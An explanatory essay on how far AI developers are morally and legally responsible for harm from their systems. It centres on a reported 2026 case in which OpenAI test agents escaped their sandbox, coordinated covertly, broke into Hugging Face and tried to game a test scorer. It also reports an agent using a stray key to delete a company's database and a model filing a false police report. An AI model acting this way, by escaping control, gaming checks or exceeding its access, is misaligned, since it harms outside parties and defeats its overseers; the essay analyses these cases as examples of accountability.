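# AI companies' responsibility for harm caused by their systems, and whether disclosing the risks is enough

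## What is an AI company being asked to answer for?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a handful of other companies train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. They also publish much about the dangers of these systems, in documents such as safety frameworks and system cards. A safety framework is a company's plan for assessing severe risks and for what it will do at set levels of danger. A system card is a report, published with a new model, on its abilities, tests and safeguards. When one of these systems causes harm, people disagree about how much of the blame and the cost belongs to the company that trained it, and about whether it matters that the company had published the risks.

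A July 2026 incident raised many of the difficulties at once. AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs an online repository where people share AI models and datasets. An agent is a model with tools that let it take actions as well as write text.

OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well models can find and use security flaws. It ran the models without some of the safeguards its public products have, to see the models' full ability. It believed it had cut the agents off from the internet, but they found a way out and broke into Hugging Face's servers between July 9 and July 13. METR and Redwood Research, research groups that OpenAI asked to investigate, identified 1,200 agents that had traded messages on an improvised message board, 700 of which joined the attack, according to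 Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

OpenAI first reported that the agents were looking for the answers to the test. METR and Redwood found that the agents could already produce answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it into accepting those answers. The break-in was unnecessary even for that purpose and did not improve their scores, because OpenAI's own version of the scorer did not check how an agent had arrived at its answer.

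The damage was real but limited. Hugging Face reported in *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that the intruder had reached some internal datasets and several credentials. The company rebuilt the affected machines, told the police, and advised its users to replace their access tokens. It found no sign of tampering with the models it hosts for the public. Forlini (2026) reported in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that the agents had also set up a base in an application left unsecured by a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud company. OpenAI (2026) reported that its agents had entered four accounts in all, on four outside services, during the incident.

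OpenAI was slow to notice what its agents were doing. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one of its teams saw an agent using a message board, and also forbidden internet access, as early as late May. In early July the agents' activity crashed an internal system. Security staff repaired it and testing resumed, but the people leading the repair did not know what the message traffic meant. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intruder had touched OpenAI's data. An internal alert went off at OpenAI on July 19. The company connected its agents to the break-in on July 20 and told the public on July 21.

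### Who is who, and how the harm arrives

The developer trains the model. A deployer uses it in a product or service, and a user works with the result. A third party is someone who gets hurt without having built, bought or used the system.

In a smaller accident from April 2026, they were separate parties. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a coding agent at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. The agent hit a login problem, found a key in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the company's live database. Anthropic had trained the model, Claude Opus 4.6, and Cursor had built the coding tool around it. PocketOS was the user, and the rental businesses that depended on PocketOS had no part in these choices.

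In the July incident, OpenAI trained the models, ran them and gave them their task, so it was the developer, deployer and user, and Hugging Face was the third party. The case is simpler than most because no customer was involved in causing the damage.

A different kind of harm falls on the user. In 2024 New York City launched MyCity, a chatbot that advised people on running a business. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes how it told business owners that they could take a cut of their workers' tips and fire employees for reporting sexual harassment. An owner who followed that advice would have broken the law while relying on the city's guidance. The city was the deployer, between the owner and whoever trained the underlying model. Families' lawsuits over chatbot conversations also concern harm to users.

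Sometimes a user uses the system to harm somebody else. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to try to break into about thirty organizations, and had succeeded in a few cases. The hackers obviously did wrong, and the argument is over what the developer owed to their targets.

At both PocketOS and Hugging Face, an AI system did damage that nobody had told it to do. OpenAI wrote of "dangerous actions that no human directed," which is accurate but incomplete. People at OpenAI chose the test, gave the agents an enormous amount of computing power to keep trying, and left the usual protections off. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI safety engineer, argues in PBS's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test?* (2026) that machines going rogue is the wrong story. Clément Delangue,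 Hugging Face's chief executive, made a comparison to a dishwasher in CBS News' *Hugging Face CEO Clément Delangue on "Face the Nation with Margaret Brennan"* (2026). People let a dishwasher run without checking each step, and they have a problem if they put the wrong product in it. In his view, engineers built an autonomous system and made some mistakes.

Three Harvard researchers, Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain, want to sort AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether a person or organization can answer for them, roughly as medieval English law sorted dogs and wolves. In Farrar's account, MyCity is a Pomeranian, low in risk and with a clear owner, while a system that ranks emergency-room patients is a pit bull, dangerous but also owned. Farrar treats the July agents as a kind of wolf, which is dangerous and has no owner. That placement is doubtful. The agents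 escaped control, but they had an owner throughout, who came forward eight days after the attack ended, so they seem closer to the pit bull.

### Four meanings of "responsible"

The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart used a story about a drunken sea captain to show that the word "responsible" has many meanings, as *Hart on Responsibility* recounts. The captain is responsible for his ship in different senses before it sails and after it sinks. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) adapted Hart's scheme to AI. A party may have caused a harm, be morally to blame for it, be legally liable for it, or have a duty that comes with its role, such as a duty to prevent harm. Porter and colleagues hold that an AI system can cause harm but cannot be to blame or liable for it, since it is neither a moral agent nor a legal person. Any payment or apology therefore has to come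 from a human being or an institution.

Causing harm is the easiest of these to establish. Porter and colleagues suggest a broad test, under which something is a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions that were together sufficient for the outcome. By that test, the causes of the July break-in include OpenAI's decision to run ExploitGym, a flaw in software from the company JFrog that the agents used to reach the internet, Hugging Face credentials that somebody had left exposed online, and weak points in Hugging Face's own servers. Hugging Face was the victim, yet the test counts its weak points as a cause too, so causation alone cannot settle who should answer.

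Blame requires more than helping to cause harm. *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009), by the philosopher Antony Duff, sets out the two usual conditions, control and knowledge. If a visitor knocks over a vase because a child has run into him, or because someone has just put it behind the door he is opening, he helped to cause the breakage but is not to blame. JFrog's position looks much like the visitor's, because its flaw was unknown at the time.

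OpenAI's position is harder to defend. In its favor, the agents got out by combining previously unknown flaws, and *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) quotes Delangue himself as seeing "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. But there were warning signs in May, and although OpenAI already had systems that checked its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, it did not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is somewhat generous, because OpenAI has since improved the monitor with the incident in mind.

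In Duff's example, a driver whose steering suddenly fails is not to blame for hitting a parked car, unless he had neglected to have his car checked. The unknown flaws in OpenAI's systems correspond to the failed steering, and its monitoring corresponds to having the car checked. OpenAI's wording is inconsistent on whether it was at fault. In the technical report, which Forlini quotes, OpenAI wrote that early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, which concedes a cause. In the summary it published the same day, it wrote "should have," which comes close to conceding fault, and added that the incident should never have occurred.

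Duff also distinguishes having to answer for a harm from being to blame for it. A driver who dents a parked car owes its owner an explanation, even if he swerved to miss a child or the dent was a pure accident. OpenAI's reports are an answer in this sense, and a fuller one than many companies give. But the people owed an answer may still find it inadequate.

Legal liability is a duty to compensate, and it has its own requirements. The law firm Mishcon de Reya writes in *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* that the agents' actions would likely have fallen under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking statute, if a human had performed them. But the statute requires intent, and no individual directed the actions. In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) treat whether a company is legally exposed when the intruder is an autonomous agent as an open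 question. Legal experts in Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* expect civil suits to depend on negligence, the failure to take reasonable care, so plaintiffs would have to show that the harm was foreseeable.

No court has had to decide this for Hugging Face, because Delangue did not sue. He asked OpenAI for the complete records of what its agents had done and for $100 million worth of computing. OpenAI had agreed to neither when The Next Web published *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* in July. A company can thus cause harm and more or less admit fault without anyone forcing it to make amends. Conversely, strict liability makes a party pay even if it took reasonable care, and *What's my role?* (2024) points out that the law can hold someone vicariously responsible for a harm they did not contribute to at all.

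*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) describes the duty to prevent harm as an obligation, attached to a role, to guard against the harms that one's activities impose on others. This duty concerns future harm, so a party can have it without being to blame for anything. Hugging Face, for example, had to close the holes in its servers to protect its users. Other developers that test hacking agents had no part in the July break-in, but they now know what can happen, and Anthropic soon reported intrusions from its own tests. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, the typical respondent rated developers of general-purpose models as highly or primarily responsible for nearly all of 24 risks, and users as moderately responsible at most. Those who govern AI received similarly high ratings to developers. The experts were rating who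 should deal with each risk, which does not settle who must legally pay after harm occurs.

### Four ways to respond

Proposals for dealing with harm from AI mostly combine four responses. Disclosure means a company gathers and publishes information about its risks, tests and incidents, by choice or because a law requires it. Liability makes a company compensate people after they have been harmed. Voluntary restraint is a company's decision to delay, limit or stop development or release. Regulation sets rules of conduct in advance and gives a public body the power to enforce them.

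| Response | Who decides | Who enforces | Before or after harm | In the July 2026 incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The company, or lawmakers where it is compulsory | Nobody, or a regulator where it is compulsory | Both: system cards before, incident reports after | OpenAI's statements from July 21 and its report of August 26 |
| Liability | A court, if someone sues | The courts | After, though the prospect of paying can change conduct earlier | No lawsuit from Hugging Face |
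| Voluntary restraint | The company | Nobody outside the company | Before | OpenAI paused some training and put its largest planned run on hold |
| Regulation | Lawmakers and agencies | An agency, through fines or orders | Mostly before | No federal law aimed specifically at frontier developers |

Liability and regulation are binding constraints because someone other than the company can enforce them. Voluntary restraint is not binding, since the company can end it at any time. Disclosure falls in between. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) explains that the Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that misrepresents the safety of its product, so even a voluntary statement carries some legal risk. Where a law requires disclosure, a regulator can punish a company for failing to disclose, but the requirement does not by itself stop the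 company from doing what it has disclosed.

Governments are already choosing among these. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the White House would rather rely on lawsuits than on new rules, while Congress drafts bills. The European Union has gone further with regulation. According to *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026), the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks during both development and use. Deployers of high-risk systems must follow the instructions and put competent people in charge of oversight.

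The words "during development" matter because OpenAI never meant to release the model that drove the July attack, so a rule that applied only at release would have come too late. Delangue made this point to CBS News and concluded that the government should require companies to disclose cyberattacks by their agents and should promote open models, which anyone can download and run. His company hosts such models and gains from their spread, but he is right about the timing.

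A duty to report attacks would still have left a gap. Merken and Scarcella note that a US company that discovers alarming behavior in testing may have no clear obligation to tell the public if there is no data breach, harm to consumers or effect on investors. The forbidden internet access that an OpenAI team saw in late May was an example of such behavior. Outsiders did not learn that the trouble had begun that early until August, when OpenAI staff described it at a security conference.

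## Do developers deserve special blame when their systems cause harm?

Several parties usually contribute to a harm that involves AI, and more than one of them can be at fault. Some people think that the developer deserves more blame than the rest. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The developer foresaw that its system might do serious harm.
2. It had more control over that danger than anyone else did.
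3. It stood to profit from taking the risk.
4. It imposed the risk on people who had not agreed to it.
5. It could have refrained.
6. Anyone who does all this deserves more blame for the resulting harm than the others who helped to cause it.
7. So the developer deserves special blame.

Premises 1 to 5 are factual, so they may hold for one harm and fail for another, even at the same company. Premise 6 is a moral claim. The argument is strong when a system harms outsiders in a way its developer had reason to expect, as happened at Hugging Face. It is weaker when somebody deliberately misuses a model, or when nobody had thought of that kind of harm.

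### What developers foresaw

Leaders of AI companies have talked about catastrophe for more than a decade. In November 2026 four nonprofit groups sued five developers to stop them from building more advanced models, and Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* collects what the defendants and their leaders have said:

| Speaker | Date | Statement |
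|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, now head of SpaceX's AI business | October 2014 | Developing AI is like "summoning the demon" |
| Sam Altman, now head of OpenAI | February 2015 | Superhuman AI is "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" |
| Sam Altman | 2015 | "AI will probably most likely lead to the end of the world" |
| Elon Musk | April 2023 | AI has the potential for "civilization destruction" |
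| Google DeepMind | April 2025 | Human-level AI could plausibly arrive by 2030 and could do harms that "permanently destroy humanity" |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | September 2025 | There is about a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" |
| Anthropic | November 2026 | The whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident |

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta used milder words, listing among his concerns keeping control of superintelligence "so it serves rather than endangers us." The plaintiffs picked these lines to win an injunction, so they are not a fair sample of what the speakers think. Only Amodei gave a number, and "really, really badly" could describe outcomes much less severe than extinction. Still, the earliest of these warnings came from Musk and Altman before they helped found OpenAI in December 2015.

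Blame does not require certainty that harm will occur, so a developer who knows only a vague probability of harm may still be blameworthy. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a handbook on AI, uses the example of a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. The driver did not know she would have a seizure on that trip, but she knew that she might and what could happen if she did. She was able to weigh that risk against her wish to drive, and she drove anyway. The chapter treats this as enough for moral responsibility. A developer whose chief executive puts the odds of disaster at one in four seems to know at least as much as the driver did.

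In one respect the driver knows more than Amodei does, because doctors have records of how often people with her condition have seizures. Nobody has a record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate his 25% figure. It is a judgment, and a critic could reasonably deny that it amounts to knowledge.

That does not excuse the developer, because blame for taking a risk depends largely on what the risk-taker believes. Someone who thinks there is a one in four chance that a gun is loaded, points it at a stranger and pulls the trigger does something terrible, even if the figure was a guess. Likewise, an executive who sincerely believes there is a 25% chance of disaster needs a very good reason to go on. If the executive stated that figure without believing it, the fault is misleading the public instead.

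A better objection is that a developer who foresees one harm does not necessarily foresee another. The handbook chapter argues that a user of a self-driving car cannot predict a particular crash but should know the kinds of crash that can happen. Amodei has warned of a large-scale biological attack. That warning would count heavily against Anthropic if someone used its model to make a pathogen, but hardly at all if the model deleted a customer's database.

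Recent incidents are better evidence than predictions of doom that developers can foresee the more ordinary harms. The complaint lists several that the press reported in the fall of 2026. An OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health database, and an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false report about an unsolved murder. A developer that tests such agents today cannot plausibly call a break-in unforeseeable.

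### Control over a system that learns

The developer chooses the training data, the safeguards and the tests, and decides whether to release the model, so no user has comparable power over it. Yet Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argued that the makers of learning machines have too little control over the machines' behavior to deserve blame for it.

Matthias wrote that the operating manual ordinarily determines who is responsible for what a machine does. The maker specifies what the machine will do, and an operator who switches it on accepts responsibility for the results. Someone who burns down a house with a candle is at fault, but if the candle explodes, the maker is at fault, because people don't expect candles to explode.

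Machine learning gradually undermines this arrangement. A conventional programmer writes every instruction and can find and fix every error. Training a neural network adjusts a large set of numbers, called weights, and Matthias held that nobody can tell from them what the network has learned. Reinforcement learning works by trial and error, so a system that keeps learning while in use will make mistakes, and its maker has to allow them. An autonomous agent may also act where its maker cannot see it.

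Matthias imagined a robot dog that learns that galloping saves its battery, and then runs into a child. The maker did not program the gallop, and the parents did not ask for it. He thought nobody controls such an act well enough to be justly blamed for it, and he called this a responsibility gap. He considered it unrealistic for society to avoid the gap by giving up learning machines. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) report in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* that some scholars believe the gap already exists.

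One reply is that developers can be at fault for releasing an unpredictable machine in the first place. The driver with epilepsy had no control over the car during her seizure, but this did not excuse her. The handbook chapter adds the example of an army officer who gives a weapon to a child soldier. The officer cannot control what the child does next, but is surely to blame if the child shoots civilians.

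Matthias partly conceded this in a footnote, where he allowed that the maker of a learning elevator might be responsible for selling it if the manual did not properly warn of the dangers. His gap therefore concerns blame for the machine's particular act. The argument for special blame requires only that the developer be to blame for building, testing or releasing the machine, which it controls. A developer that pleads unpredictability also strengthens the case that it foresaw the risk, because it admits to knowingly releasing something it could not predict.

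Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, go further and call the whole idea of a responsibility gap incoherent. They define a gap as a case in which blame is fitting for what an artificial agent did, but it is impossible to blame any human being. Their argument against it has three steps:

- If blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone.
- Nobody can have a reason to do what cannot be done.
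- So wherever blame is fitting, it must be possible to blame someone, and there is no gap.

The argument succeeds largely because of its definition of the gap. Someone who shares Matthias's worry can drop the word "fitting" and still object that learning machines will injure more and more people with nobody at fault. That objection is coherent, and the situation it describes would be bad.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks give a more useful account of where blame goes. Some harms are accidents for which nobody deserves blame. In other cases, people are indirectly to blame because of something they did earlier. A drunk driver may be unable to steer properly, but he could have stayed out of the car. Similarly, when a self-driving car crashes, the fault may lie with engineers who were negligent long before. They say that a machine has a "control gap" when it has less control over its actions than morality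 requires of something in its position. The designers, engineers, manufacturers and regulators who make its operation possible have a duty to close that gap.

A responsibility gap could still arise if a system caused a kind of harm that nobody could have expected, as the handbook chapter accepts. But OpenAI could have expected a harm like the July break-in, because it was testing the system's ability to hack.

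### Other contributors and deliberate misuse

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands" in a 1980 article about public officials. When many people contribute to a decision, it is hard to identify anyone responsible for the result. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996, listing it among four barriers to accountability. Another barrier was the habit of treating software bugs as inevitable, which resembles the excuse Matthias later offered for learning systems. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) revisits Nissenbaum's analysis for machine learning.

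The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. The handbook chapter uses the disaster to distinguish the problem of many hands from a responsibility gap. A crew member had gone to sleep with the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the ship had design faults. Several people were to blame, but it was hard to work out how much blame each deserved.

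Maximilian Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* (2024) that a developer's blame does not shrink when more people contribute to a harm, because other people's contributions do not excuse one's own. In one of his examples, Carol has written software that speeds up a car whenever its sensors detect clear conditions, but it sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the car's owner, has fitted tires that grip badly in the wet. The car speeds up in fog and skids. Neither choice would have caused the crash alone, but in Kiener's view Carol and Dan must each answer for all of it.

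Kiener uses "answer" in Duff's sense of owing an explanation, which is a weaker demand than blame. On his argument, a developer must still answer for harm when many others were involved, but the argument cannot show that the developer is the most to blame. That depends on what each party knew and could have done. In the PocketOS accident, it is far from obvious that Anthropic was the most to blame. Anthropic knew the model best, but Cursor had built the tool around it, and a key that could delete the database was sitting in an unrelated file.

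Developers have their best defense when someone deliberately misuses their system. *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021), an article on causation in criminal law, traces this defense to the legal philosophers H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré. They held that a second person's "free, deliberate, and informed" act normally relieves the first person of responsibility, if the second means to exploit the situation and the two are not working together. Glanville Williams, another legal scholar, gave a moral reason: a person's will is the prime cause of what that person does, so a later wrongdoer who is sane, informed and under no pressure replaces the first person as the one responsible. The hackers who used Claude Code in 2025 fit this description well, so on this view they were responsible for the break-ins and Anthropic was not.

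As a general rule, this excuses too many people. The same article discusses a police officer who shoots at a suspect and kills the person the suspect is using as a human shield. The officer's shot is deliberate and may be negligent, but the suspect remains responsible for the death. Courts often ask instead whether the later act was foreseeable, though legal causation has further rules.

*Guns how could I have known they'd kill people* (2009), a post on a business ethics blog, raises a similar question about a gun store in Phoenix. Mexican police had recovered one of the store's rifles after a shootout with drug traffickers that killed eight agents. Someone else chose to fire, but a gun dealer can foresee that guns will be used to kill people.

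Blame for foreseeable harm must also have limits, or every maker of kitchen knives would share the blame for stabbings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* gives an extreme case in which a doctor fails to prescribe an effective contraceptive and the child born as a result grows up to commit murder. Nobody would hold the doctor responsible for the murder.

For AI, it seems reasonable to ask how likely the misuse was, how much the model added to what the wrongdoer could have done without it, and how easily the developer could have prevented it. A model adds a great deal when it finds unknown security flaws for a beginner, but almost nothing when it drafts a threatening letter.

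Blaming the developer doesn't require leniency toward the person who misused its system. In *Accountability and Intervening Agency*, Bazargan-Forward (2016) argues that a person who exploits someone else's conduct to do wrong also wrongs that person, by making them accountable for the result. So Anthropic could be accountable to the hackers' targets and have its own grievance against the hackers. But people who plan an attack are normally worse than a company that fails to stop them, so misuse can justify some blame for the developer, though rarely more than the attacker deserves.

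Developers cannot use this defense when an agent causes harm that nobody told it to cause. No second person freely chose the break-in at Hugging Face, for example. A deployer's carelessness does not meet Hart and Honoré's test either, because a careless act is not a deliberate attempt to exploit the situation.

### When may a company put others at risk?

AI systems can endanger third parties who, unlike customers, never agreed to terms of service. That cannot be enough to condemn a developer, because everyone who drives a car also endangers strangers without asking them. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks compare a drunk driver with a sober one who crashes because the sun was in her eyes. The sober driver is not to blame, however tragic the result, because her driving posed an acceptable risk. They suggest that the acceptable level of risk may be lower for machines than for people, but they do not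 give a general method for determining it.

The simplest test is whether the expected benefits exceed the expected harms. Matthias gives the example of a machine that looks for lung cancer where no experienced pathologist is available. It will give some patients false alarms, but he thinks society accepts this because the benefits outweigh the risks. Kiener notes that AI may soon drive more safely than people and already outperforms them in fields such as medical diagnosis. If so, holding it back also leads to deaths, and the people it would have saved have not agreed to that either.

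Taken literally, this test can justify extreme gambles. A 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people alive today amounts to 80 million expected deaths. About 60 million people die each year, so a technology that halved that number would offset those expected deaths in less than three years. With a 25% chance, it would take about 67 years. These calculations leave out future generations, whose loss would make extinction much worse. They also count postponing a death as preventing one, which overstates the technology's benefit.

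A more basic problem with comparing the gamble to doing nothing is that the developer could also have waited. If another year of testing would bring the same benefits at a lower risk, the benefits do not justify the extra risk. Even a developer with large benefits to offer therefore has to explain why it could not have been more careful. Matthias's claim that society cannot do without learning machines does not explain this, because a society can want such machines without needing a particular company to release a particular model this month. The reply that a rival would have released one anyway raises separate issues.

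Adding up benefits and harms also ignores who receives each. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed in 2003 that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Driving roughly meets this condition, because most people benefit from roads, and legislatures, acting for the public, have required licenses and insurance.

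In 1972 the legal scholar George Fletcher emphasized reciprocity, meaning whether people impose similar risks on each other. Drivers do, but a pilot endangers people on the ground who do not endanger the pilot. Fletcher thought this difference explained why pilots must pay for damage on the ground even if they flew carefully.

A frontier developer is much more like the pilot. A shopkeeper who has never used its models cannot put the developer in comparable danger. She may gain from better medicine or cheaper services, which counts in the developer's favor under Hansson's test. But a fair system would also compensate her if she were harmed, and Anthropic's own warning about insurance suggests there might not be enough money to do so after a catastrophe. If everyone died, there would be nobody to compensate. So the case for blame is strongest for very large risks to outsiders, even though those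 risks also come with the largest potential benefits.

Profit matters less to blame than people tend to assume, because a charity that released the same model with the same precautions would be equally careless. Profit does give a company a motive to play down danger, and it makes Altman's 2015 prediction of doom sound worse, since he added that "there will be great companies created" in the meantime. It is also a reason to make the company liable for the cost of the harm, whether or not it deserves blame, much as employers are legally liable for their employees' wrongs, an example the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives.

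### The company, its leaders or its engineers

Blaming "OpenAI" or "Google" leaves open whether any individual did wrong. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks note that a company's procedures can lead to a decision that none of its members directly supports. Philosophers who study groups commonly treat companies as moral agents in their own right. The philosopher David Copp argues that if somebody must be to blame for a wrong, but every employee has a good excuse, then the company itself is to blame.

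Veluwenkamp and Hindriks object that a company might respond only to its own interests and never to moral reasons, which would make it no more suitable for blame than a small child. Frontier developers would struggle to use this excuse, since they regularly give moral reasons for their decisions. Even if the excuse did apply to one of them, the blame would probably pass to the people who set the company up that way.

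Company leaders are the strongest individual candidates for blame. They issued the warnings, and they have the authority to delay a model or pay for more safeguards. According to the handbook chapter, someone who orders a wrong is also morally responsible for it, even if someone else carries it out. But a chief executive who feared catastrophe in general may not have known about a particular unmonitored test.

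In *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, Chinmayi Sharma (2025) argues that engineers are central to the problem. In her account, they either do not know how to build better systems or work for profit-seeking companies that tell them not to. Her main example is the hundreds of AI tools that developers produced for hospitals early in the COVID-19 pandemic, some of them built, tested and deployed within four weeks. Reviewers later found basic errors in how the developers had trained or tested the tools, and judged none of them ready for patients. Sharma wants engineers to need a license to build commercial AI products, and to risk losing it if their work falls below a minimum standard.

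Her two kinds of engineer deserve different treatment. Those who build a system for hospitals without knowing how to make it safe are at fault much as an unqualified surgeon would be. Those who follow orders have a partial excuse, because somebody else makes the final decision and they may lose their jobs if they refuse. A license could help them refuse by giving them a professional duty to cite.

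An engineer who sees a specific danger has a heavier responsibility than one who only shares the general worry. A team at OpenAI noticed an agent's forbidden internet access in late May, and the company's leaders may not have known about it. If the team reported it and nobody acted, most of the blame belongs higher up, but the team's members deserve some of the blame if they kept it to themselves.

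## Is a company less to blame if someone else would have built the system anyway?

A developer using the replaceability defense argues that it is not to blame because someone else would have built much the same system anyway, perhaps with less care. It may make this argument even if it accepts that it foresaw the danger and could have chosen not to build the system.

Anthropic has set out this argument most fully. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argues that some dangers may appear only in systems near human level, and that some safety methods work only on large models. Safety researchers who don't work with the most advanced systems would therefore miss much of what they need to study. Dario Amodei, the company's head, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that not building AI either deprives people of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers." In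 *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argued that the risk from AI isn't fixed and depends on who builds it and how, so a careful company could leave the world safer than if the company had never existed.

OpenAI began with a similar thought. In 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that if AI was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to build it first. OpenAI wrote in its 2018 charter that it must be at the cutting edge to influence how AI affects society. The argument is a weaker justification for starting Google DeepMind, since Google was the front-runner Altman wanted to beat, but it can still justify continuing.

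The defense that someone else would have built the system anyway mixes the claim that a company's participation makes no difference with the claim that it makes things better. These claims do not fit together well, because if the company's absence would change nothing, its presence is not lowering the risk. If the company does have enough influence to lower the risk, it could also raise it.

### Taking part makes no difference

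The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this argument in a 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. He imagines a scientist who takes a job improving chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that his country would do better to drop the research, but says, truthfully, that someone else will do it if he refuses. Glover observes that this argument would excuse almost anything, because somebody is always willing to be a hired killer. Yet he finds it hard to refute for anyone who, like him, judges acts by their consequences.

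Glover thinks the usual reply, "what if everyone did that?", fails. A fair version would ask what would happen if every qualified biologist accepted such a job whenever an equally qualified one would otherwise take it, and the answer is that nothing would change.

Glover puts more weight on side effects. A scientist who refuses weapons work can do something useful instead, which his replacement might not have done. His refusal also makes weapons work slightly less respectable, and he can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Some side effects, which Glover calls spirals, reinforce themselves, as when people sell a currency because others are selling it. A frontier developer probably has much larger side effects than a lone scientist, because its entry gives rivals a reason to hurry and investors a reason to fund those rivals.

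Glover also gives an example of harm done in tiny portions. A hundred bandits raid a village, and each steals one villager's lunch of a hundred beans. A week later they feel guilty, so they return and each take one bean from every bowl instead. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, but they all go hungry again. Glover concludes that each bandit has done a hundredth of the total harm, which is equal to taking one whole lunch. The speed of an AI race is also a matter of degree, so a company's contribution to it does not fall to zero just because others contribute too.

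Still, *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of Pomona College course notes, explains that Glover accepts that an act is not wrong if it makes no difference once all its effects are counted. People who think in terms of collective responsibility disagree. Suppose two factories each dump enough poison into a river to kill all the fish. Each can truthfully say that the fish would have died anyway, and if that were a good excuse, nobody would be responsible for the dead fish. The broad test of causation that Porter and colleagues suggest avoids this result because it counts both factories as causes.

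In *Consumer Complicity and the Problem of Individual Causal Efficacy*, Katz likewise argues that a shopper's purchase contributes to a producer's wrongdoing even when the producer has far more buyers than it needs. Katz grants that the contribution may be too small for it to be clear that the shopper must avoid it. This does little to excuse frontier developers, because there are only a handful of them and each one's contribution is therefore larger.

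Governments use the same excuse for selling weapons. Christensen's *Selling Weapons to Oppressive Regimes* cites Philip Hammond, a former British foreign secretary, among those who have argued that an oppressive regime would get its weapons from somewhere anyway. Christensen replies that the sale itself can harm the regime's victims. *The Morality of Substitution Intervention* examines a stronger argument from British politicians, that arming Saudi Arabia can be laudable as well as permissible. AI companies argue in the same way when they claim that the world is better off with them in the AI race.

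### Taking part makes things better

In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams described George, a newly qualified chemist who cannot find work. George is in poor health, and the strain of his wife's job is hurting their small children. An older colleague can get him a job researching chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. If he refuses, the job will go to a man who doesn't share his objections and will advance the research faster.

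If we judge by consequences, George should take the job. Williams objected that this reasoning makes George as responsible for what the other man would do as for his own actions, and gives George's deepest commitments no more weight than anyone else's. But Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021) points out that Williams does not say the advice to take the job must be wrong.

Glover was unimpressed by appeals to integrity. In another of Williams's cases, soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives and offer to free nineteen if a visitor shoots one. If the visitor refuses, he avoids killing anyone himself, but nineteen more people die. Glover could admire a man who couldn't bring himself to shoot and still think he chose wrongly.

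Glover's reply helps a company that makes things better, but a frontier developer's position differs from George's in two ways. First, George keeps the zealous man out of the laboratory by filling a vacancy, whereas a new AI company adds a competitor and leaves OpenAI and Google in the field. Second, George is useful because he would work slowly, and his colleague's plan would backfire if he sped up the research. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic is currently winning the race.

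Even the most careful developer can make the world more dangerous by entering the field if its entry makes everyone hurry. Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of catastrophe is 12% if a company stays out. Its careful lead would cut that to 10%, but the hurry would add 3 percentage points, bringing the chance to 13%.

| Points added by a faster race | Chance of catastrophe if the company enters | Compared with staying out (12%) |
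|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 2 points lower |
| 1 | 11% | 1 point lower |
| 2 | 12% | No change |
| 3 | 13% | 1 point higher |
| 5 | 15% | 3 points higher |

A company that can't tell whether the true figure is 1 point or 3 doesn't know whether it is helping. Even a single point matters a great deal if the catastrophe would kill everyone.

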